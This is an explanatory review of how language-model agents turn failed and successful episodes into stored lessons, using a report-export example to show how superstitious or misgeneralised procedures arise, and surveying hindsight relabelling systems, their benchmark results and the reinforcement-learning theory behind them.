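# Learning from parts of failed agent episodes, and the risk of superstitious procedures

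## How agents turn past episodes into lessons, and what makes a procedure superstitious

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, so whatever it finds out in one task is lost to the next unless something records it. After a task, many recent systems have a model read the record of what the agent did and save a few sentences of advice, which the agent gets as part of its input in later tasks.

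Designers want to draw lessons from failed attempts as well as successful ones, because a failed attempt usually contains stretches that went well. But those stretches can include steps that didn't contribute to the good result. Once such a step is in the agent's notes, the agent may repeat it indefinitely. This report calls the result a superstitious procedure. The term goes back to B. F. Skinner's pigeon experiments of the 1940s. In organisation theory, Barbara Levitt and James March used a related term, "superstitious learning", for cases where firms draw a convincing but wrong link between their actions and their results.

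### The agent loop and its record

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, give a compact description of how such an agent runs. It has an instruction $q$ and a text memory $M$. At step $i$ the environment (a website, say) is in state $s_i$ and yields an observation $o_i$. The model $L$ turns all of this into an action, and the action changes the environment:

$$L(q, M, o_i) \to a_i, \qquad T(s_i, a_i) \to s_{i+1}.$$

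The loop runs until the model issues a stop action or reaches a step limit. An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. The trajectory is the record of an episode, including the observations, the actions and usually the model's stated reasoning. A substep is a part of the trajectory with its own aim, such as retrieving a file from a database, and it can succeed or fail regardless of how the episode ends. The outcome label is a single mark of success or failure for the whole episode.

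Most of what follows concerns $M$, which is ordinary text, normally part of the prompt. Changing $M$ changes the agent's behaviour but leaves $L$ unchanged, which is what "in-context memory" means here. Such memory uses few resources, people can read it, and it works with commercial models whose weights are not public.

### From trajectory to lesson

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential version of the idea for language-model agents. Its agent retried the same task several times. After each failure, a model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, and the agent kept the last one to three reflections for its next try.

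In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) carried lessons from one task to another. They gave a model a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, along with the current list of rules, and let it add rules, edit them, or vote them up or down. A new rule starts with a count of two and is removed when its count reaches zero. They chose this voting scheme partly because even a successful run can be poor and produce misleading rules.

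When their agent had no ready-made examples to learn from, Wang and colleagues instead kept only episodes that a model had judged successful. They had a model turn these into reusable routines for sub-tasks, such as "search for a product on Amazon", with the specific product replaced by a placeholder. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) objects that this leaves no way to learn from failures, recoveries, or runs that succeeded inefficiently.

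A current form that uses both kinds of episode comes from Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*. Its cycle has six steps.

1. Record: the agent attempts a task and the system keeps the trajectory.
2. Judge: a language model, the same one that drives the agent, reads the task, the trajectory and the final state of the page, and outputs "success" or "failure".
3. Extract: the model reads the trajectory again, under one of two instructions depending on the label, and writes at most three memory items. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content.
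4. Store: the system adds the new items to the memory as they are.
5. Retrieve: when a new task arrives, the system compares its wording with that of past tasks and fetches the items from the most similar one.
6. Act: the items go into the agent's prompt, along with a request to discuss at each step whether to use them. The new trajectory then goes back to the start of the cycle.

Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept storage and retrieval this simple so that any gain would come from the content of the items. As a side effect, nothing in the cycle removes bad items.

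The two instructions in the extraction step share most of their wording. Both tell the model to think first about why the trajectory succeeded or failed. After a success, it must then summarise what it learned, and after a failure, it must write down lessons or preventive strategies. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, compared the published wording with the released code and found that the code's failure instruction also includes the line "Prefer concrete, actionable recovery procedures over abstract principles." Nakayashiki points out that the failure wording presupposes that something about the run was at fault. The success wording likewise presupposes that something in the run explains the success. Neither instruction gives the model an explicit option to attribute the outcome to luck rather than to what the agent did.

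Systems differ in whether every run must produce a memory. In *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model that writes memories may answer that there is nothing to update. *Ask Only When Needed* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt for facts and experiences that requires at least one memory per run, however minor. Its separate prompt for failed runs requires the correct way forward and rules out any explanation of why the attempt failed. The agent that later reads such an entry gets a trigger and a remedy, but not the reasoning it would need to check whether the remedy fits.

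### A report in the wrong format

In the example used throughout this reference, an agent must export a report from a company's web dashboard and email it to a client. It logs in, clears the browser's cache, exports the report as a CSV file (a plain table of figures) and sends it. The client needed a PDF, so the episode fails.

Suppose logging in was necessary, because the dashboard shows nothing without it, but clearing the cache did nothing, because the dashboard builds every report afresh. Clearing the cache was then an idle step, which is an action that accompanies a success without affecting it. The CSV export succeeded as a substep, with every figure in place, but it also caused the episode to fail.

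A model asked to draw lessons from this trajectory could write several things, and they go wrong in different ways. It helps to have a measure. For a step $x$ under conditions $c$, let

$$\Delta(c) = P(\text{success} \mid \text{do } x, c) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{skip } x, c),$$

where the runs being compared are alike apart from that step. Success can mean success at the whole task or at a substep, as long as it means the same on both sides.

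Suppose the lesson is "Clear the cache before exporting." Here $\Delta$ is zero, in this episode and in every later one on this dashboard. The lesson is in memory only because an export once worked after the agent had cleared the cache. That makes it a superstitious procedure, meaning one kept because it once accompanied success, though it does not help cause success. A useless step that the agent keeps because a manager insists on it is not the agent's superstition. $\Delta$ can also be negative, for example if clearing the cache sometimes logs the agent out.

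"Send reports as PDF" is true of this client and would have made the episode succeed, but the task fails when the agent applies it to an accountant who has to load the figures into a spreadsheet. This is a misgeneralised lesson, which is true of the case it came from but which the agent applies where its conditions do not hold. $\Delta$ was positive in the original case and is negative in the new one. This lesson needs a condition attached ("for this client"), whereas the cache lesson needs deleting. Nakayashiki describes a real instance in which some models wrote the advice to switch to another tool after an error within a run, then applied it to their first choice in the next run, before any error had occurred.

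The model might also write "The dashboard cannot produce PDFs." This was already false during the episode, and a look at the export menu would refute it. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent that learned by keeping notes had a memory file containing the false belief that towers must be thrown rather than placed. But a superstition can rest entirely on true statements, such as "I cleared the cache, and then the export worked." Ye and colleagues sort memory entries into facts about the environment and how-to procedures. This division is useful here because an agent can often check a fact by looking, while checking a procedure means running the task without the procedure.

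Finally, the lesson might be "Open the attachment before sending it." This would not have saved the episode, since the CSV file opened without trouble. But exported files are occasionally damaged, so over many runs $\Delta$ is slightly above zero, and opening the file takes one extra action, which makes the lesson a harmless precaution. Clearing the cache would also be a harmless precaution if the dashboard sometimes served last month's figures from the cache. Reading the cache lesson is therefore not enough to tell whether it is a superstition or a precaution, because that depends on how the dashboard works.

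The claim that a lesson is harmless also needs evidence. On web tasks, Ye and colleagues observed that general cautions drawn from failed runs, such as waiting for a page to load or verifying before submitting, did more harm than good in later tasks. They rewrote the instruction for failed web runs to allow only concrete mistakes, such as choosing "Month" when the goal called for "Year". In the report example, the new instruction would allow "sent a CSV when the client needed a PDF" but not "be careful with attachments".

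### Why one label is not enough

Shinn and colleagues note that useful reflection is difficult because it requires working out where the model went wrong, which is the credit assignment problem of reinforcement learning. A rough count shows how little a single label helps. If each of the four steps in the report episode can be needed, idle or harmful, there are $3^4 = 81$ possible descriptions of the episode. If we also assume, generously, that an episode fails exactly when at least one step is harmful, the label "failure" rules out only the $2^4 = 16$ descriptions with no harmful step and leaves 65. The label rules out even less if the episode could also have failed through bad luck or because the agent didn't take a step it should have.

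A success narrows the possibilities further, but it doesn't show whether clearing the cache is needed or superstitious. It leaves the 16 descriptions in which every step is either needed or idle, and clearing the cache is needed in half of them. More data of the same kind doesn't help. If the agent clears the cache every time, even a hundred successes include no run without that step, so they can't be used to estimate $\Delta$, the difference between runs with the step and runs without it.

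Pairing a failed run with a successful one, as Zhao and colleagues do, only partly solves the problem. Suppose the agent tries the report again, exports a PDF this time, happens to skip clearing the cache, and succeeds. The two runs now differ in two ways, and a model comparing them could attribute the success to either. If the second run also clears the cache, the comparison correctly identifies the file format as the cause, but the useless step is now part of a successful trajectory. Zhao and colleagues also have the model look for shared good practices in batches of successes from different tasks, where a habit like clearing the cache would appear repeatedly.

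*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives two reasons why memory makes this worse than it would be within a single conversation. First, a false pattern in memory stays available for every later task, whereas the same mistake in ordinary reasoning would disappear with the response. Second, the agent's actions produce the next trajectory, so acting on a pattern once can shape the evidence for acting on it again. In the report example, the agent reads "clear the cache", clears it, exports successfully, and then stores another success that included clearing the cache.

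Some systems build the feedback into how they rank entries. In Cai and colleagues' design, every entry the agent retrieves during a successful run gains a point of priority, which makes it more likely to be retrieved again. An entry about the cache would gain its point whether or not it helped. Cai and colleagues note that a reward for the whole outcome cannot isolate whether a particular retrieval helped, and they train their agent by comparing continuations with and without the retrieval. But the priority count does not include such a comparison for individual entries.

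A model can follow a pointless rule from memory even when it recognises the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a case on school arithmetic in which a false memory had tied a doubling operation to the word "Tuesday". The model doubled and answered 122, although it recognised in the same response that the right answer was 61. This is a single illustrative case and doesn't show how often such errors occur. Capable models may often notice and ignore pointless rules, especially when asked, as in ReasoningBank, to discuss each item before using it.

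### Who decides that a step went well

Some episodes end with an external check. WebArena, a widely used benchmark of web tasks, compares the agent's final answer or the final state of the site with a predefined goal, and software benchmarks run test scripts. Intermediate steps are rarely checked this way. The dashboard may display "export complete", which is decent evidence that the export worked. It may also display "cache cleared", but that is evidence only that the cache is empty, not that emptying it mattered. In these systems, the model itself usually has to read the trajectory and decide which parts to keep.

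Often the model also supplies the final label. Shinn and colleagues worked with a text-based household game that signals only whether a task is complete. To decide when the agent should reflect, they used either a language model's verdict or a hand-written rule, which triggered reflection if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than thirty actions. Such a rule detects that an agent is stuck but doesn't identify the step that caused it. Ouyang and colleagues compared their judge's labels with the true outcomes on WebArena's shopping tasks and found that 72.7% were correct.

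A wrong label adds noise and also selects the wrong instruction. Suppose the original request was only to export the report and email it, without specifying a format. A judge given that trajectory, which includes a login, a complete export and a sent email, may well output "success". The model then has to explain why the run succeeded, and it could credit any of the four steps, including clearing the cache.

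Ouyang and colleagues list this dependence on a model's judgement as a limitation, but the agent's success rate barely changed when they simulated judges that were right between 70% and 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence about superstition than about average performance, since a useless step that adds one click can stay in memory for a long time without changing the success rate. Even a perfect judge would not eliminate superstition, because the correct label for the report episode is "failure", which gives no information about the cache.

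## Benchmark results of systems that reuse failed episodes

One reason to learn from failed episodes is that there are so many of them. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) estimates that standard training pipelines discard 60% to 75% of the trajectories they collect because the runs failed.

A trajectory that missed its goal can still be a good record of reaching a different one. In the report episode, the same actions would have succeeded if the request had been "export the report as a CSV file and email it". Hindsight relabelling treats the episode as a success at that request. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, and at least three systems have adapted it for language-model agents. All three reportedly score higher with it, though they check the result in different ways.

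### ECHO: rewriting the run

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) presents ECHO, a system for an agent that handles one request after another in the same environment, with no external signal of whether it succeeded. ECHO goes through four steps after each episode.

1. Summarise: a model condenses the trajectory into its main phases. It must mention every object the agent found and leave out individual moves and redundant actions.
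2. Name goals: the model lists goals the agent could have pursued, given what it saw.
3. Rewrite: for each goal, the model writes a short procedure that starts from the agent's usual starting point.
4. Keep the shorter version: if memory already holds a procedure for that goal, the system keeps whichever of the two is shorter.

In one example, the agent tried to pick up a grey key and failed, but saw a grey star on the way. Given the same trajectory, Reflexion produced general advice about executing the pick-up action correctly and avoiding unnecessary turns. Agent Workflow Memory, which learns only from successes, stored nothing. ECHO stored a three-step route to the star. The agent had never picked up the star, so the model went beyond relabelling and wrote a success that hadn't happened.

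Hu and colleagues tested ECHO on XMiniGrid, a simulated grid of rooms that the agent sees only partly. They used ten worlds, each with four objects spread over four rooms. In each world the agent got sixteen requests to pick up a randomly chosen object, with up to 64 steps per request, and everything returned to its starting place between requests. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of an agent without memory and 42% higher than that of the next best method. Adding the keep-the-shorter rule to Agent Workflow Memory raised its score only slightly, so most of ECHO's advantage probably came from the rewriting.

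These gains are large, but the setting suits the method. Objects never move between requests, so a note on where to find the grey star stays true. Much of what ECHO stores here is where an object is and how to get there. All the experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones, and a stronger agent might need less help finding objects.

In the second benchmark, PeopleJoinQA, the agent answered 248 questions across five organisations by searching documents and messaging simulated colleagues. Here the model produced only one rewritten procedure per episode, because adding many at once made the prompt too long. ECHO beat the agent without memory but was 4.6% less accurate than Reflexion, the most accurate method. ECHO and Agent Workflow Memory both saved about 1.6 messages per question, and the best method varied by organisation.

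Since the model invents these procedures, Hu and colleagues checked whether they work. They took 40 from XMiniGrid, put each one in the agent's prompt and asked the agent to reach the goal it described. The agent succeeded in 34 cases. In four of the six failures it departed from the instructions, and in the other two the procedure contained an impossible step. This is decent evidence that most of the procedures can be carried out, but weaker evidence that they help, because Hu and colleagues report no matching runs without the procedure, and the agent could have found some of the objects anyway. The test also would not have detected unnecessary steps in a procedure.

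### What the shorter version leaves out

Hu and colleagues justify the rule of keeping the shorter procedure with minimum description length, the idea that the shortest adequate description of something is the best one. But the rule only compares the lengths of the two texts. The system doesn't run either procedure before choosing, so it doesn't test whether the shorter one is adequate.

Replacing a stored procedure with a shorter rewrite sometimes removes an unnecessary step. If memory holds "log in, clear the cache, export, send" and a later rewrite reads "log in, export, send", the cache step disappears. But if the agent is already logged in when the next episode starts, the model may write "export, send". That version is shorter still, so it replaces the good one, and it fails the next time the agent starts logged out.

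Hu and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that a very short entry saved early would block every later one. They report that this is very rare because the model can decline to propose a goal, and they suggest a more precise rule as future work. The option to decline protects against goals the model can't find a way to reach, but is less useful when a goal is reachable and its procedure is missing one step.

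Other systems shorten trajectories based on what each step did. *EchoPath* (2026), which is unrelated to ECHO, has a model select the steps worth replaying from a successful run on a graphical interface. It instructs the model to drop exploratory clicks and redundant moves but keep preparatory steps, such as closing a pop-up, even if they look unrelated to the task. A step also counts as possibly needed if the screen changed right after it. This would protect the login, and it would also protect clearing the cache, since the message "cache cleared" changes the screen.

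*Success Leaves Detours* (2026) works backwards instead. It starts from the facts that must be true at the end, such as "the gate is open", and searches back through the trajectory for the actions that produced them, then for the actions that produced whatever those actions required. Clearing the cache produces the fact that the cache is empty, but the search drops this step if no later action requires an empty cache. The method's weakness is that the system has to estimate what each action requires. If it wrongly lists an empty cache as a requirement for exporting, it keeps the superstitious step.

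*LAMB* (2026) defines an action as redundant if, judged by what the agent knew beforehand, it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and meets no precondition of a later step. By that standard, looking into an unexplored room isn't redundant, even if the room turns out to be empty. A stored lesson can still omit the search once the agent knows where the object is, provided the object doesn't move, as in ECHO's gridworld. But in an office where the colleague who holds a document changes jobs, an agent following the shorter lesson would go to the wrong person and have no instructions for finding the right one.

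### AgentHER: changing only the goal

Ding's AgentHER leaves the trajectory as it was and writes a new request to fit it. It has four stages.

1. Detect the failure: a classifier, either a set of keyword rules or a language model, names the type of failure and discards runs with nothing usable in them or with serious flaws, such as observations the agent made up.
2. Extract outcomes: the system lists what the agent did achieve, using only facts that appear in its observations.
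3. Relabel and verify: one model, GPT-4o mini, writes a natural-sounding request that the run would satisfy. A second model with different training, Qwen2.5-72B, then judges whether the run really satisfies it. The system makes up to three attempts.
4. Package: the system turns each accepted pair of request and trajectory into training examples.

The system normally requires both judges to be confident, but a fallback accepts some requests on a slightly lower score from the first judge alone. It accepted 71.5% of 3,000 failed runs on WebArena and 75.5% of 5,000 on ToolBench, a benchmark of calls to online services. Three annotators checked a sample of the WebArena pairs. With one judge, 10 of 169 accepted pairs (5.9%) were invalid, compared with 4 of 137 (2.9%) with two judges, so the improvement is based on only a few cases.

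Ding trained models on 500 successful WebArena runs, with and without the relabelled failures, and tested them on 200 tasks that were not used to collect the runs. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, solved 17.8% of the tasks after training on successes alone and 26.5% with the relabelled failures added. Across four models, the gain was 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on WebArena and 7.6 to 11.4 on ToolBench. Runs that were incomplete or broke one of the user's constraints helped most. Runs that ended in a tool error added only about two points, which makes sense because a crashed run contains little that went well.

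When Ding attached random requests to the failed runs as a control, Qwen2.5-7B still solved 20.4% of tasks, 2.6 points more than with successes alone. So part of the 8.7-point gain doesn't seem to depend on the request matching the run. The model may learn from seeing more examples of how to operate a website. The remaining 6.1 points are still good evidence that accurate relabelling matters.

AgentHER mainly trains weights, so its results apply only indirectly to in-context memory. A useless step in one of 2,144 training examples is diluted by the others, but an agent given the same step in a list of ten lessons reads it on every task. In one variant that leaves the weights unchanged, GPT-4o solved 28.4% of the WebArena tasks with eight relabelled examples similar to the current task in its prompt, compared with 13.7% for the base model and 29.9% after training. This is the most encouraging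 result here for in-context reuse. However, Ding reports no run with eight ordinary successes in the prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the failures and how much from having examples at all.

### BREW: running the new task

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025), BREW builds a library of written "recipes" for an agent. For each failed run in a sample, a model summarises what the agent did and where it went wrong, then writes a new task that fits this behaviour. The agent attempts the new task from scratch in the environment, a grader marks the result, and another model draws lessons from the new trajectory. By contrast, ECHO doesn't execute its rewritten procedures before storing them, and AgentHER relies on judges.

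In BREW, about half of the failed runs become passes when the agent runs again with a relabelled task as its instruction. The second run doesn't test the original trajectory, because the agent may take a different route. But every relabelled success is a run in which the agent actually completed the new task it was given.

Kirtania and colleagues compared the full system with and without relabelling on three benchmarks: OSWorld (operating a desktop computer), τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) and SpreadsheetBench. On OSWorld, they ran the agent with two models.

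| Benchmark | No memory | BREW without relabelling | BREW with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, o3 | 53.30 | 56.80 | 61.70 |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.2 | 63.04 | 65.83 | 68.34 |
| τ²-Bench | 56.63 | 59.14 | 62.50 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.30 | 46.80 | 48.50 |

Relabelling helped in every row, and also when two simpler methods replaced the search method that BREW uses to refine its recipes. This consistency is impressive given that the relabelled material on OSWorld came from only about ten failed runs.

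Relabelling also gives the system more experience, which confounds the comparison. The agent runs extra tasks, and the model makes about 40% more calls while building the library. A fairer comparison would give the version without relabelling the same number of extra runs on ordinary new tasks. Accuracy on the training tasks rose from 78% to 84% on OSWorld but fell by almost six points on each of the other two benchmarks. Since the test scores went up, the drops may just mean that the recipes fit the training tasks less closely.

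Kirtania and colleagues explain the benefit by how relabelling changes the lesson the model writes. After a failed run, the model writes that an approach doesn't work, but if the run is relabelled, it writes that the same approach leads to success. They see this as a way to recover knowledge that would otherwise appear only as a warning. They are right about the CSV export, but both lessons are wrong for clearing the cache, because that step did nothing in either run.

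### Positive lessons without a new goal

A system can also take positive lessons from a failed run without inventing a goal for it. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes dual-polarity memory, in which a model writes up to two success lessons and up to two failure lessons from every episode, whether it succeeded or failed. The report episode might yield "log in before looking for the report" and "confirm the file format before exporting". After each block of tasks, the model merges the new lessons into two lists of at most ten lessons each.

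The instruction for writing lessons forbids writing a success lesson just because an inappropriate action happened to get a useful response, or a failure lesson just because a sensible action got an unhelpful one. The instruction for merging lessons states that a success lesson doesn't prove causation, and that high confidence requires support from several independent episodes. These are good warnings, but they don't rule out a lesson to clear the cache. Clearing the cache looks reasonable, so the warning about inappropriate actions doesn't apply. And if the agent does it every time, several independent episodes will seem to support it.

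The main experiment used GPT-5.5 on tasks that require finding and calling the right tools among many, with 720 scored episodes in each condition.

| Lessons shown to the agent | Needed tools found | Task-relevant calls that were correct | Turns | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| Failure lessons | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| Success lessons | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
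| Both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures made the agent search more widely, and lessons from successes made it more efficient. All three kinds of memory improved the answers significantly, but the differences among them were small enough to be due to chance. The warnings about luck were present throughout, so the experiment doesn't measure their effect.

The environment also makes credit assignment unusually easy. A call succeeds only if it matches the reference solution, and a call to any other tool returns a failure message, so an unneeded tool can't appear to work. On a real dashboard, the button that clears the cache works even when the task doesn't require it.

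One stored lesson, from a second benchmark with simulated file operations, has the opposite problem to superstition because it could lead the agent to skip a useful step. The lesson is to trust a tool's success message and skip further checks unless the message is ambiguous or there are signs of an error. It was based on a few cases in which the agent listed a directory after deleting or copying something and found nothing wrong. Such checks may well be unnecessary in that simulation, but they would be a sensible precaution on a system where deletions sometimes fail silently, so the lesson would not generalise to such a system.

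Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, sort the steps of a single failed run into two groups. A step is "degenerate" if it repeats the previous command or triggers an error message, and "effective" otherwise. They record the model's internal activations for each group, work out the main direction in which the two differ, and add it to the activations during later tasks. Because the memory is a set of numbers rather than text, using it requires access to the model's internals, and nobody can read it to look for bad advice.

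With Qwen3-8B, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 36.3 when the system chose between this contrast and one between whole successful and failed runs. The average was 37.9 with written routines alone and 41.9 with both methods. A language model checked the sorting and found that the rules wrongly flagged 0.6% of good steps and missed 6.3% of bad ones. But the model used the same criteria as the rules, repetition and error, so clearing the cache once without an error would land in the "effective" group and count as correctly sorted.

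Several more cautious systems take only warnings or corrections from failures. *CONTRAMEM* (2026), which compares several models' attempts at the same task, allows only diagnoses, warnings and recovery advice if every attempt failed, and tells the model never to invent a recipe for success. In the same situation, *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) has the model compare the least bad attempt with the worst and write down what to avoid and how to correct the next try. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) likewise asks for ways to prevent failure when it analyses steps from a failed trajectory. *RRM* (2026) justifies this caution by arguing that a correct outcome validates the strategy behind it, while a failed run supplies only a hypothesis about what went wrong. It is right about failed runs, but a correct outcome validates only the run as a whole, not every step in it.

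Keeping only warnings from failed episodes loses the parts that worked, such as the complete CSV export. It can also still produce superstitions, because a model can blame a step that did no harm. *PEARL* (2026) guards against this by removing a behaviour from its failure memory if the same behaviour also occurs in successful runs. In one case, the agent had to "like" payments that involved a user's siblings. The successful and the failed run both began by looking up how the contacts app records relationships. The failed run then checked only who had sent each payment, so it found only two of the eight. The rule prevented the lookup from being blamed for the failure. It would also rightly prevent clearing the cache from being blamed, but that wouldn't show that clearing the cache was useful.

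### A valid demonstration and a necessary step

Most of the checks so far test whether a trajectory, or a procedure based on it, reached a goal. If it did, it is a valid demonstration of that goal, even if some of its steps were unnecessary. Finding out whether a particular step was necessary requires a comparison with runs that leave it out. Ding's definition of a valid new goal requires that the observations support everything the goal implies and that both judges be confident that the run achieves it. Neither condition concerns individual steps, so even a perfect judge would accept a relabelled report episode that includes the cache step.

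One of Ding's examples from AgentHER illustrates the gap. The agent had to find which of a user's open issues on a software project had not been updated in the last 30 days. It found 11 open issues, applied a filter that returned the 8 with recent updates, and concluded that none were out of date, although by its own figures 3 were. The new request asked for all the user's open issues, with labels and dates. Both judges accepted it, reasoning that the run had retrieved all 11 issues and that the filter no longer mattered. But the filter is still in the trajectory, and the agent's closing summary mentions only 8 issues. The filter is at best unnecessary for the new goal, and an agent that copied it would leave out 3 issues.

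Asking a model to justify each step doesn't establish that the step was necessary. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) instructs the model to show that each key decision in a successful run was necessary by citing what happened next. This probably weeds out steps with no visible effect. But a model could truthfully answer that the export worked straight after the cache was cleared, even if clearing it was unnecessary.

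*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a step in a successful run was necessary by removing it, along with any later steps that become impossible without it, and replaying the rest in a simulator. If the task still succeeds, the step was redundant. The test would identify the cache step as redundant, because the report would still go out without it. Removing the login would make the export impossible, so the task would fail.

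A failure after removal is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes the clothes. The return trip is part of a pointless detour, but removing only the return leaves the agent in the bathroom and the task fails. The return trip's $\Delta$ is therefore positive if the agent has gone to the bathroom and zero if it hasn't. To handle this, Wen and colleagues test the steps in order and leave out those already found redundant. This removes the bathroom trip first, which makes the return redundant too. Their method can't test steps that only gather information, such as examining an object, because a replay repeats a fixed list of actions and doesn't show what the agent would have done without the information. They label all such steps necessary by default. They use the labels to train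 a model's weights, but the same test could in principle be used to check a written procedure.

Average scores don't supply the missing evidence. A memory can help on some tasks and hurt on others, so even an average gain can hide harm. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* reprints results for a memory method called ACE, which scored 43% overall on four groups of 50 tasks, compared with 45% without memory. ACE raised the score on vehicle-control tasks from 36% to 56% but cut it on trading tasks from 54% to 14%.

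*Learning by Doing* (2026) reports wins and losses separately for an agent that reads written "skills" compiled from verified runs. The agent attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without. A task counted as a win if the agent passed at least two attempts with the skills and at most one without. Depending on the model and its settings, there were 73 to 94 wins and 14 to 32 losses. Some wins and losses are presumably due to chance. But in three to nine of the losses per setting, the agent had read the skill written for that task, and the teacher agent had passed it.

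## Theory of relabelling a failure as a success at another goal

Relabelling raised benchmark scores for ECHO, AgentHER and BREW, but the scores alone don't show where it is safe to use. For agents that learn from many episodes, this is largely established by two theorems from reinforcement learning, where the technique began. Relabelling is sound if an action always has the same effect in the same situation. If the effect depends partly on chance, relabelling can make a gamble look better than a deliberate action that works twice as often.

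### How hindsight experience replay works

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to estimate each action's value, which is how much reward the action leads to. If the agent has different goals at different times, the value also depends on the goal. The goal-conditioned value $Q(s, a, g)$ is the reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ while trying to reach goal $g$.

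These values are hard to learn when reward is sparse, meaning that the agent gets a reward only for reaching the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit at a time and has to reach a target pattern. Forty bits have about a trillion patterns, so an agent flipping them at random will almost never reach the target and get a reward to learn from. But every episode is a good record of how to reach the patterns it passed through. The paper compares this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

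Their method, hindsight experience replay or HER, has four steps.

1. Act: the agent pursues goal $g$ and stores each transition, made up of the state $s$, the action $a$, the next state $s'$ and the goal $g$.
2. Substitute: the system stores extra copies of the transition in which a goal $g'$ that the agent reached later in the same episode replaces $g$. Four copies per transition is a common choice.
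3. Recompute the reward: $r(s', g')$ is 1 if the next state satisfies the new goal and 0 otherwise. (Andrychowicz and colleagues use 0 and −1.)
4. Update: the system draws stored transitions at random and adjusts the value of each one.

$$Q(s,a,g') \leftarrow Q(s,a,g') + \eta\left[\,r(s',g') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g') - Q(s,a,g')\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the action's value as estimated from this transition and its current estimate. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Apart from the substituted goal, this is ordinary Q-learning.

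In 2017, this change let a standard algorithm solve the puzzle with up to 50 bits instead of 13, and let a simulated robot arm learn to push, slide and pick up objects. The method is still widely used. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) calls it "ubiquitous" for tasks with a yes-or-no reward at the end.

Andrychowicz and colleagues justify replacing the original goal by noting that a goal influences the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. For example, a hockey puck slides the same way wherever the net is. This is true of the original goal, but Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) picks the substitute goal after the puck has stopped, so the substitute carries information about where the puck went.

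### Environments without chance

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that HER's relabelling does no harm in a deterministic environment, where the state and action fully determine the next state. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that while exploring it has some chance of trying every action in every state. Under these conditions, the average HER update is a correct Q-learning step. The true values are a fixed point, so once the estimates reach them, the updates leave them unchanged on average. If the number of states is finite, this is the only fixed point.

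The proof uses the fact that Q-learning gives correct values if, for each state, action and goal, the next states appear in the replayed data as often as they would in reality. HER can violate this condition, because the copies labelled with $g'$ over-represent the next states that led to $g'$. But in a deterministic environment, each state and action has only one possible next state, so HER cannot over-represent it. Relabelling then only changes how often each combination of state, action and goal appears, and the other two assumptions ensure that every combination appears sometimes.

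Arithmetic is a clean example. The 2026 paper *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* applies the idea to language models by relabelling a derivation that gave the wrong answer with the result it reached. Suppose the question was 3 × (4 + 5) and the model worked out 3 × 4 + 5 = 17. The working is correct for 3 × 4 + 5, and it will be correct every time.

The theorem is about values, though, and doesn't imply that every step of a relabelled run was useful. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent from the report example has logged in. For the goal "have the CSV file", exporting at once has a value of 1, while clearing the cache first has a value of 0.9 because the reward comes one step later. HER will learn to skip the cache step, provided the agent sometimes exports without it. An agent that always clears the cache violates the theorem's assumption about exploration.

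A system that copies relabelled runs doesn't make this comparison. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) contrasts HER with goal-conditioned supervised learning, which imitates the relabelled run and ignores the evidence that the run's actions missed the original goal. A written procedure based on one relabelled run is closer to imitation than to HER, so the theorem offers it little protection, even on a perfectly predictable dashboard.

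HER can also credit an action with a result that was already in place. *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) adds an action to the bit puzzle that changes nothing and ends the game. After relabelling, this action always counts as a success, because the new goal is the pattern that was already there. The label is correct for that pattern, but a neural network may generalise from it and start to favour the action for other goals. An action that ends the game also breaks the assumption that the agent can always reach every state. Manela and Biess discard a relabelled copy if the state before the action already satisfied the new goal. In the report example, this would stop the cache step from getting credit for the agent being logged in, but not from getting credit for the export that came after it, which is a matter of credit assignment.

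### Environments with chance

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) gave an early warning about relabelling. It describes a hypothetical action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the episode. Relabelling whatever state the agent reached as the goal would always make this action look perfect in hindsight.

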